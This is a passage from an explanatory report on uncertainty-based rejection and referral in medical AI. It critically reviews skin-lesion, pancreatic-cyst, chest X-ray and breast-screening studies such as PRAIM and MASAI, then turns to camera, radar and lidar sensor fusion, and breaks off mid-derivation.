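The skin-lesion results look much better. Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, trained a network to use a magnified photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site to decide whether the lesion needed a biopsy. They split 10,010 records from a public archive so that each patient's images stayed in one subset. Accuracy was 92.4% without referral, 95.1% when the system referred the most uncertain 10% of cases, and 98.2% when it referred 20%.

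The network made 761 errors, and referring a fifth of the cases reduced them to about 144, but the paper doesn't report sensitivity after referral. The network originally missed 149 of the 1,954 lesions that needed a biopsy, so in principle all the remaining errors could be misses. Sensitivity on the accepted cases would then be at most 92.6%, almost the same as before referral. If the remaining errors were all false alarms, sensitivity would be 100%.

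The worst case is unlikely, because Mahin and Li report an average uncertainty of 0.12 for correct answers and 0.65 for wrong ones, and say that missed lesions in particular got high values. A count of the misses left at 20% referral would show whether it happened. The simulation also leaves out the specialist's mistakes. A specialist would have to beat the network's error rate on the referred cases, which was about 31%. Measuring that rate properly would also require better labels, because most of the benign labels in the archive come from expert consensus rather than tissue samples.

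Aktas, Durak and colleagues' 2026 preprint, *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, used a smaller sample but a harder test. It covers 170 cysts of a type that sometimes turns into cancer, drawn from seven hospitals, and the model was always tested on cysts from hospitals that had contributed no training data. Laboratory analysis had shown 107 cysts to be low-risk and 63 to be high-risk. The model classified 67.1% correctly, only slightly more than the 62.9% it would have got by calling every cyst low-risk. It correctly classified 81.3% of the low-risk cysts and 42.9% of the high-risk ones.

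Average uncertainty was 0.76 for high-risk cysts and 0.73 for low-risk ones. A clinic would want high-risk cysts to score higher, but the gap is small compared with the variation between individual cysts. The reported standard error of 0.02 for 63 high-risk cysts implies that their scores typically differed from the average by about 0.16. Ranking by uncertainty would therefore send high-risk cysts to a radiologist only slightly more often than low-risk ones. This is weak support for Aktas and colleagues' inference that the algorithm's uncertainty shows where its predictions are unreliable.

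The paper's figures for accuracy after referral are inconsistent. It gives 73.0% after referring 30% of cases and 78.3% after referring 50%, but also claims 80–85% after referring 30–40%. The first two figures come from the more detailed analysis, but even they may be too high because the researchers tuned the uncertainty score on the same cases they used to measure accuracy.

An accuracy of 73% also does not show that the model classified the accepted high-risk cysts correctly. At 70% coverage, the model accepts 119 cysts. If it accepted all 107 low-risk cysts and classified 87 of them correctly, but misclassified all 12 high-risk cysts it accepted, its accuracy would still be 73%. The real mixture was probably less extreme, but the published accuracy does not rule this one out.

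| Study | Test cases | Source of the test data | Accuracy, all cases → accepted cases | Sensitivity on accepted cases | Did anyone read the referred cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, digestive tract | 5,909 images | Same collection, other image sizes | 68.3% → 85.2% (25% coverage) | 61.1% | No |
| Mahin and Li | 10,010 records | Same archive, other patients | 92.4% → 98.2% (80% coverage) | Not given | No |
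| Aktas and colleagues | 170 cysts | Other hospitals | 67.1% → 73.0% (70% coverage) | Not given | No |

The study with the largest sample and the highest accuracy had no external data, and the study with data from other hospitals showed a small gain from a low starting point. This is a reason to expect the skin-lesion system to be less than 98.2% accurate in a new clinic.

The assumption that an expert will correct the referred cases is weakest for the pancreatic cysts. Every patient in that study had undergone surgery or needle sampling because doctors were already suspicious, and Aktas and colleagues say that such cysts are difficult for expert radiologists too. A brain-tumour study gives some idea of how often an expert might repeat a model's mistakes. In *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* (Majib, Rashid and colleagues, 2026), a neurosurgeon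 reviewed all 262 images that the model had misclassified in cross-validation. He would probably have given the same wrong answer for 83 of them, almost a third. However, he was judging single slices, and in practice he would have had the whole scan. He also knew that the model had been wrong, which may have made its mistakes easier to spot.

### Why rejection can widen the gap between groups

The same averaging can hide differences between groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on five image and text datasets, rejection raised average accuracy but tended to widen the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the system rejected more inputs.

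One of the five sets contained chest X-rays where fluid around the lungs usually appeared together with a support device, such as a pacemaker. A network can classify most of these images correctly by detecting the device instead of the fluid. It then makes confident mistakes on patients who have only one of the two, and a reject option based on confidence fails to reject them.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect using the margin, which is the network's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The system accepts an input when the margin is far enough from zero in either direction. Suppose the margins in three invented groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the system rejects inputs with margins between −1 and 1.

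| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy on accepted cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Groups A and B both benefit, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. Group C gets worse, because rejection removes the middle of its curve and leaves more confidently wrong cases than confidently right ones. If 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group C, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, and that figure alone doesn't show that group C got worse.

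For symmetric curves like these, Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy rises with rejection if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below, given a further condition on the curve's shape. Real margins need not be symmetric. Accuracy on the abnormal endoscopy images started at 46% and still rose to 61%, presumably because some findings were obvious and others subtle. Accuracy on the high-risk pancreatic cysts started at 43% and could have risen or fallen, so a separate figure for accepted high-risk cysts is needed to show which happened.

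Equalising accuracy by setting a separate threshold for each group can mean rejecting almost all of one group's cases. The system would have to reject all but 0.4% of group B's cases to reach the 84% accuracy that group A has without any rejection, and no threshold helps group C. Jones and colleagues instead changed the training so that the network performed about equally well on every group before rejection, and found that rejection then improved accuracy in all of them. In the same year, Lee and colleagues proposed training the network so that a given confidence score means the same in every group. Both methods require a group label for each training case. That is a problem for skin lesions, because Mahin and Li's data did not include skin type, and the archive they used leans towards lighter skin.

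Averages over several diseases can be misleading in the same way. *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that scores each image for four findings, using three collections of X-rays. The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the finding gets a higher score than a random image without it. Rejection lowered the AUC in 4 of the 12 combinations of finding and collection. The largest drop was for consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where rejecting 43% of the images lowered the AUC from 73.3% to 68.0%.

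Rejection can lower the AUC because the system rejects images with probabilities near 0.5. An image with consolidation and a probability of 0.5 still ranks above most healthy images, so rejecting it removes an image that was raising the AUC. The system keeps an image with consolidation and a probability of 0.05, which lowers the AUC.

The paper's summary table compares rejection methods by their average AUC over the four findings, which it lists as 0.79 without rejection and 0.83 with entropy-based rejection. But the four values listed for entropy-based rejection average 0.80, and the one for consolidation fell from 0.87 to 0.77.

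As Aperstein and colleagues describe it, the system accepts an image if its confidence is high for at least one of the four findings. It may therefore accept an X-ray because it has high confidence that the heart is of normal size, even if its confidence about consolidation is low. No radiologist would then see the image unless the system could also refer single findings.

### One number for a whole curve

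Researchers often summarise the risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is roughly the average selective risk over all possible thresholds. A lower AURC is better. In the first table of this report, the model was wrong on images 4, 8 and 10 of the ten mammograms. Averaging the selective risks at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% coverage gives 0.153.

Suppose that a second network classifies nine of the ten correctly but makes its only mistake on the image it is most confident about.

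| Images accepted | Errors, first network | Errors, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

The second network's AURC is 0.293, nearly twice as high. Yet it makes no more errors than the first at any coverage of 40% or above, and fewer at 80% and above. Its AURC is higher because one error among one, two or three accepted images is a very high error rate, even though no clinic would run a system that accepts so few.

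In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed a revised metric called the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. Each point on the curve therefore equals coverage × selective risk, which is the network's part of the system risk. An early mistake then counts as one error in ten at every threshold. The first network scores 0.11 and the second 0.10, which reverses their ranking.

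The revised measure suits a clinic better because it tracks how many wrong answers reach patients. It still averages over thresholds the clinic will never use, counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, and leaves out the fallback for rejected images. If the second network's one mistake is a missed cancer and the clinic plans to accept only the three most confident images, the first network is the safer choice, even if it scores worse on the revised measure.

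*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of single cervical cells. Averaging roughly halved the AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and reduced the number of errors without rejection from 31 to 25. But the averaged pair missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. If a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the single network is better when the system cannot reject any inputs.

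The averaged pair made no mistakes on its 667 most confident images, so all 14 of its misses were among the other 250. The single network made its first mistake after only its 168 most confident images. A laboratory that referred the least confident 27% of images could therefore prefer the averaged pair, despite its lower sensitivity without rejection, provided that the person reading the referred images caught the abnormal cells.

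The 73% coverage without errors is optimistic because Albzour and Lam used the test labels to locate the first mistake. A single confident error on another set of cells could reduce it drastically. The images also contain nearly three abnormal cells for every normal one, whereas screening laboratories see more normal cells than abnormal ones. The AURC advantage also depends on the calculation, since averaging over the five test parts gives a 52% reduction but pooling all the answers first gives 72%.

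### What a report should state

A study of a reject option should choose its threshold before testing and then give four counts at that threshold, separately for patients with and without the disease:

- all cases
- accepted cases that the system classified correctly
- accepted cases that it misclassified
- rejected cases

A reader can calculate coverage, sensitivity and specificity from these counts without relying on an average. The counts also show the sensitivity on accepted cases and the share of all diseased patients that the system found by itself. For the endoscopy images, sensitivity on accepted cases was 61%, but the system found only 13% of all diseased patients by itself.

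The study should break these counts down by hospital, type of finding and patient group, because a group can have a high rejection rate, a low sensitivity on accepted cases, or both. The number of diseased patients in each group matters as much as the percentage, because a system that misses none of ten accepted cancers could still have a true miss rate of 26%. Some data sets cannot support such a breakdown. The endoscopy collection, for example, does not identify which images came from the same patient.

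The study should say who read the rejected cases, what other information they had, how long they took and how often they were right. It should also test the same readers on all the cases without the system, since the readers and the system together may do worse than the readers alone. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues leave a study of how endoscopists handle deferred images to future work. Their test deferred 4,432 images, about 1,950 of them abnormal.

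## Does referring scans to radiologists find more cancers?

Breast screening programmes can supply the missing evidence on referred cases, because radiologists already read every mammogram and the programmes record what happens to the women afterwards.

The German programme uses double reading, in which two radiologists independently read four images of each woman, two per breast. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for ultrasound or other tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 461,818 women. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their case discussed in a consensus conference, 42 came back for more tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have cancer.

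Double reading still misses many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also takes a lot of time, and many programmes are short of radiologists. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal. An AI system could help by taking over easy scans, catching cancers that radiologists overlook, or both.

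### Three ways to divide the reading

All the studies below start with an AI system that scores every mammogram for signs of cancer, but they use the score differently.

In referral by uncertainty, the system classifies the scans on which its confidence is high, and radiologists read the rest. This is the two-threshold reject option from the earlier example, in which the system clears, recalls or refers each woman.

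In triage by cancer risk, the system's score only determines how many radiologists read a scan, for example one for a low score and two for a high one. The system never decides whether the scan shows cancer.

A programme can also let the system clear low-risk scans by itself, while radiologists read all the others, including those it scores as most likely to show cancer.

Suppose one scan shows an obvious tumour and another shows a faint, ambiguous patch. Referral by uncertainty sends only the ambiguous scan to a radiologist. The other two designs may send both, and triage by risk may assign more readers to the scan with the obvious tumour than to the ambiguous one.

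If a radiologist reads the scans that the system would clear, the radiologist may find cancers that the system missed, so the study measures their combined performance. A study fully tests the system's own answers only if nobody else reads the scans it clears.

### A simulation with two thresholds

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used 1,193,197 German examinations from 2007 to 2020 to simulate referring scans to radiologists when a network was uncertain. They trained the network on scans from six screening sites, then tested it on 21,667 examinations of other women at those sites and 82,851 examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data.

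The network gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. The system automatically clears examinations that score below a lower threshold. The radiologist reads those between the lower and upper thresholds without seeing the system's assessment. If an examination scores above the upper threshold and the radiologist judges it normal, a "safety net" warns the radiologist. The researchers set both thresholds on a separate group of women. In their main configuration, 97% of the cancers in that group scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the healthy examinations scored below the upper one.

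For the simulation, the researchers used the decisions that radiologists recorded before any consensus conference. Outside the two thresholds, they replaced those decisions with the system's answers, and they assumed that no radiologist would overrule a clearance or a warning.

At the two unseen sites, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, compared with 84.6% and 91.3% for the network when it assessed every examination. The combination reached 89.8% and 94.3%, and it correctly cleared 63.0% of the examinations. At the six original sites, the combination raised sensitivity from 85.7% to 89.7% and specificity from 93.4% to 93.8%, with 60.7% cleared. The network could improve the radiologists' results despite being less accurate overall, because it was more accurate than they were on the examinations it did not refer.

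The researchers tried 16 configurations. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, at the two unseen sites. The columns show how many healthy examinations the researchers aimed to keep below the upper threshold.

| Cancers above the lower threshold (target) | Examinations correctly cleared | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8 / 95.9 | 88.3 / 95.2 | 89.0 / 94.5 | 90.6 / 92.9 |
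| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4 / 95.0 | 89.8 / 94.3 | 90.6 / 93.7 | 92.1 / 92.1 |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3 / 94.4 | 90.7 / 93.7 | 91.5 / 93.0 | 93.0 / 91.4 |
| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6 / 94.0 | 91.0 / 93.3 | 91.8 / 92.6 | 93.3 / 91.0 |

Eight of the 16 configurations beat the single radiologist on both measures. The others mostly gain sensitivity at the expense of specificity.

As in Chow's calculations, the trade-off gets worse as the system decides more cases itself. In the 98% column, raising the share of scans cleared from 44.5% to 53.1% lowers sensitivity by only 0.3 points. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is very roughly one more missed cancer for every 4,800 additional cleared scans. Raising the share from 63.0% to 73.8% lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points, or one more missed cancer for every 1,200 additional cleared scans. The upper threshold also involves a trade-off. In the 97% row,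 moving from the 99% column to the 95% column finds 3.7% more of the cancers but raises about 130 false alarms for each extra cancer found, though a consensus conference would dismiss many of those alarms.

These sensitivities are higher than they would be in practice, because the data contain only cancers that the screening programme found. Two readers together therefore have a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the 89.8% means that one reader with the system found about nine tenths of the cancers that two readers found without it. The simulation does not count cancers that both radiologists missed, whether the system flagged or cleared them. It can therefore show that the system makes up for some of one reader's mistakes, but not that it finds more cancers than double reading.

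Four of the six authors, including Leibig, were affiliated with Vara, the Berlin company that makes the system. Vara also paid for the study and helped manage and analyse the data used to develop the network. According to the paper, the authors not employed by Vara controlled the data and made the final decision to publish. The evaluation code and data are public, so others can check the table, but the network's code is not.

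### Tags and warnings in German clinics

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues studied a commercial version of the system at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara employees were again among the authors. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and issued safety-net warnings, but radiologists still read every scan. PRAIM therefore used the two thresholds of referral by uncertainty only to advise radiologists.

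Each radiologist chose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual software, so the study did not assign women to the AI group or the control group. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women, and both readers used the viewer for 107,769 of them. The control group had 201,079 women.

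This arrangement caused a problem the researchers had not foreseen. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before opening a scan. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore got more of the easy scans, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group. This imbalance would lower the AI group's cancer detection rate even if the AI had no effect.

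Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group, given its team of readers and whether it had a normal tag. They then weighted each examination by its probability of being in the other group. An AI-supported examination with a 90% chance of being AI-supported got a weight of 0.1, and one with a 50% chance got 0.5. This gives most of the weight to teams that often used both kinds of software.

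| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found a cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the AI group had a 17.6% higher detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Its recall rate was 2.5% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher. The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. The reversal presumably happened because teams that recall many women used Vara's viewer more often.

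The evidence for the adjustment is fairly good. The result hardly changed when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and an analysis with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as it should. But the main adjustment only separates scans tagged normal from the rest. Among the rest, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Differences between sites or software versions could explain that gap, but because assignment wasn't random, the AI group may also have had slightly more suspicious scans, which would raise its detection rate.

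The safety net gives more direct evidence. In the AI group:

- 3,959 examinations scored above the upper threshold
- 2,233 of them led to a warning, because a radiologist using the viewer had called the scan normal
- radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings
- 541 of those women came back for further tests
- 204 of them had cancer

More than a third of these recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven for all recalls in the group. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, which could account for most of the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that these cancers would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong, because the warning shows only that one reader had missed the cancer, and the other might have found it. Only longer follow-up will show what happened to the women behind the 1,156 rejected warnings.

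Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily help the women screened. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Treating DCIS that would never have caused problems is a harm of screening, but finding DCIS early may prevent invasive cancer later. To distinguish this harm from the benefit, researchers need to know how many cancers appear after a clear result.

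### Interval cancers in the Swedish trial

The MASAI trial measured whether referring scans to radiologists finds more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, so radiologists could not move easy scans from one group to the other.

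MASAI tested triage by cancer risk. The software, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images, according to Lund University. A radiologist read every scan in both arms.

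*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI arm had a single reader. Every 100 women therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the published figure of 44%.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the whole trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Many articles instead quote 6.1 and 5.1, which come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the interim difference was not yet statistically significant.

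The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control arm (about 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which checks whether the results rule out the new method being worse by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, but two or three more interval cancers in the AI arm would probably have pushed it above that limit.

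The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the 12% reduction that some articles report may be due to chance. To prove a reduction, the whole confidence interval for the ratio would have to lie below 1. If the ratio stayed at 0.88, that would have required more than five times as many women in the trial, well over half a million.

The AI arm also had fewer of the interval cancers that worry doctors most, with 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, and 38 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. The counts favour the AI arm but don't prove a difference.

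The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.031. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI arm: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Control arm: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The small difference from the published 73.8% comes from rounding. If the AI arm had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and still had 1.76 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they would have appeared before the next round. For each reduction of one interval cancer, the AI arm found about seven more cancers at screening. Some of the rest would have been found at the next screening, and some perhaps never.

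Overdiagnosis can't easily explain the whole gain, because Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. Specificity was 98.5% in both arms, so the additional cancers found in the AI arm did not come with noticeably more false alarms. These results are stronger evidence than PRAIM's that AI support helps radiologists find cancers.

MASAI's design doesn't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks on the images. Removing the second reader from 90% of scans would by itself tend to lower detection, so the marks, or knowing that a scan had a high score, probably more than offset that loss.

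Better reading of the same images can also find only some of the cancers that screening misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Many of those cancers may have been invisible or not yet present, so finding them would take more frequent screening or another kind of examination, such as MRI. If the same proportion applied to the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control arm, better reading could have caught only about 29.

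### Scans that nobody reads

A radiologist also read the low-scoring scans in MASAI, so its results do not show that the software can safely clear them. The radiologist's reading appears to matter, because in the Norwegian screening programme, with the version of Transpara used in MASAI, 87% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of the later interval cancers did. More than half of the interval cancers were therefore in women whose scans MASAI's rule would give to a single reader.

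Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM to estimate what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged as normal. They counted all of those scans as normal, including any in which radiologists had found cancer. The adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower.

Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the 154,891 women in the AI group whose scans were tagged normal, and found 20 cancers. Leaving these scans unread would have missed those 20 cancers but spared 1,885 women a needless recall. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false recalls, as in the earlier example, the harm and the benefit nearly balance. Leaving the scans unread would also have saved about 3,400 hours of work, or about 170 hours for each cancer found, assuming that both readers take the average of 39 seconds per scan.

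Even so, dropping the 59% of scans tagged normal would save only about 46% of the reading time, because radiologists spent longer on the other scans, an average of 67 seconds each.

The count of 20 cancers may also be too low. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. Chance or differences between the readers could explain this, but radiologists may also have looked less carefully at scans with the tag, a form of automation bias. At the control group's rate, the AI group's tagged scans would have included about 36 cancers, and under the same weighting of missed cancers against recalls, the missed cancers would clearly outweigh the recalls avoided. Both counts leave out cancers that neither the system nor the radiologists noticed. These will appear only as interval cancers, for which PRAIM's follow-up is still incomplete.

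The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well if they no longer saw the easy ones. Cancers would then be more than twice as common in the scans they read, at about 14 per 1,000 instead of 6. That could make radiologists more alert or more tired, and the recorded decisions can't show which.

The Spanish AITIC trial tested the idea prospectively. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results published in March 2026 for 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared low-risk scans without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The trial's registered plan, listed in CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, was for radiologists to read only scans with a score above 7.

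Compared with standard double reading, the AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across the whole group, that meant about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or roughly seven extra recalls per extra cancer. According to Allegretto, the increases came from ordinary mammograms. Both rates stayed about the same for digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

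Of these studies, this trial comes closest to testing the system's own clearances, but no woman in it depended on them. As ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains, each examination went through both strategies, so a woman could still get treatment if the software cleared her scan but standard double reading found a cancer in it. Using the same scans for both strategies also allowed a precise comparison. However, the trial can't measure how many interval cancers would follow if nobody else looked, because double reading would catch some of the cancers that the software missed before they could become interval cancers.

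We also cannot tell from the net gain of 31 cancers how many scans with cancer the software cleared. It could have cleared none, or it could have cleared 20 while the radiologists found 51 more in the remaining scans. A clinic deciding whether to leave scans unread needs to know how many cancers are in the cleared scans, not only the strategy's total.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, examined the more extreme option of having AI judge every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's standard for non-inferiority. One radiologist working with AI found 1.04 times as many as two radiologists. The paper advises against averaging results from ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a similar Korean study because the studies addressed different questions.

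The European Society of Breast Imaging does not yet support leaving scans unread by humans. In its recommendations, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, say that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but that radiologists should treat the current tools as an optional aid and remain free to overrule them. They cite the lack of evidence on long-term outcomes as one reason. They wrote before MASAI's interval-cancer results and AITIC were published, but neither trial followed women whose scans no human had read.

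The UK is preparing a much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which is due to start recruiting in November 2026. In February 2025, the government announced plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether one specialist with AI support can do the reading that now takes two. If that is still the design, a person will read every scan in EDITH, as in MASAI.

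An earlier study in the National Health Service shows a difficulty that EDITH's sites may face. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 archived examinations, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are far below those in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, probably in large part because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so could count cancers that screening had missed.

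The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The new scans differed enough from the archived ones that the researchers had to reset the thresholds. A badly set threshold in a triage programme gives some scans too many or too few readers. If nobody reads the cleared scans, it can leave women with visible tumours undiagnosed.

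## Can a second sensor settle what the first cannot?

A radiologist who reads a referred mammogram looks at the same image as the network, so neither can find a tumour that the X-ray did not record. A second sensor measures something else. On the foggy road described at the start, the camera receives too little light from the pale shape to show what it is, but a radar on the same car might still measure how far away it is and whether it is moving. Engineers call combining such measurements sensor fusion. How much it helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree and how often both fail at once.

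### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image.

A car that appears 37.5 pixels tall to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 40 metres away if it is 1.5 metres tall, but 32 metres away if it is 1.2 metres tall. Mistaking one height for the other therefore puts the distance out by 8 metres. Comparing successive frames reduces such errors but doesn't remove them.

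A radar measures distance by emitting radio waves and timing the echo, which arrives 0.2 microseconds later if the object is 30 metres away. The echo's change in frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Fog hardly weakens a car radar's waves because the droplets are far smaller than the wavelength, which is about 4 millimetres.

Radar is much worse at measuring direction. A beam 2 degrees wide covers 3.5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about the width of a lane, so a simple radar may not separate a car stopped in the lane from a sign beside it. Speed doesn't distinguish them either, because both approach at the car's own speed. Designers have often made the software ignore stationary objects that only the radar detects, because the car would otherwise brake for signs and bridges. A truck crossing at right angles also has almost no speed along the radar's line of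 sight, which may be part of why radar didn't help at Williston.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of infrared laser pulses. It does this in many thousands of directions, which gives a three-dimensional outline of whatever is ahead, even in the dark. However, fog and spray scatter its light much as they scatter visible light.

| Sensor | Measures directly | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
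| Camera | Direction, brightness, colour | Glare, darkness, fog, dust, a dirty lens |
| Radar | Distance, speed towards or away from the car | Stray reflections, clutter from stationary objects, weak echoes from people |
| Lidar | Distance and direction | Fog, snow, spray, dust, very dark surfaces |

A second sensor helps more with some hard inputs than with others. If glare has degraded the camera image, radar still works normally. If the object is unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck, lidar can measure its surfaces even if the system has no class for it. A shape that could be a person or a post is harder, because a post and a person standing still would both return an echo from the same place. A second sensor can generally establish that something is there more easily than it can establish what it is.

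### Switching, weighting and rejecting

One way to use the second sensor is to switch to it when the first has a problem. For example, software monitors the camera, and if the image is too degraded, the car relies on radar. This is deferral to a sensor, and it works only if the software detects the problem.

Another approach is to use both sensors all the time and weight them by their uncertainty. The software then doesn't have to classify each image as good or bad, but it needs a realistic estimate of how wrong each sensor might be.

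The software can also reject inputs on which the two sensors disagree. It passes these to a fallback and accepts the answer on the rest.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and each report a non-existent obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes. If their errors are independent, the results for three possible rules are approximately as follows:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms | Scenes rejected |
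|---|---|---|---|
| Brake only if both detect something | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | None |
| Brake if either detects something | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 | None |
| Reject if they disagree | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |

Automatic braking in the car at Williston followed the first rule, which keeps false alarms down but doubles the misses. The figures for rejecting scenes where the sensors disagree seem to combine the advantages of the other two rules, but they leave out the fallback's errors. Most of the rejections are also useless. If one scene in 10,000 contains an obstacle, a million scenes produce about 2,000 disagreements, and only about one disagreement in 10,000 involves a real obstacle. This many needless rejections is acceptable if the fallback is to measure again a tenth of a second later, but would be intolerable if the car stopped each time.

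### Combining 40 metres with 30 metres

For a distance, the standard way to weight two sensors is by the inverse of their variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose that neither sensor is biased and their errors are independent. If the camera gets weight w and the radar 1 − w, the variance of the average is

w² × σ_c² + (1 − w)² × σ_r²,

where σ_c and σ_r are the two standard deviations. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

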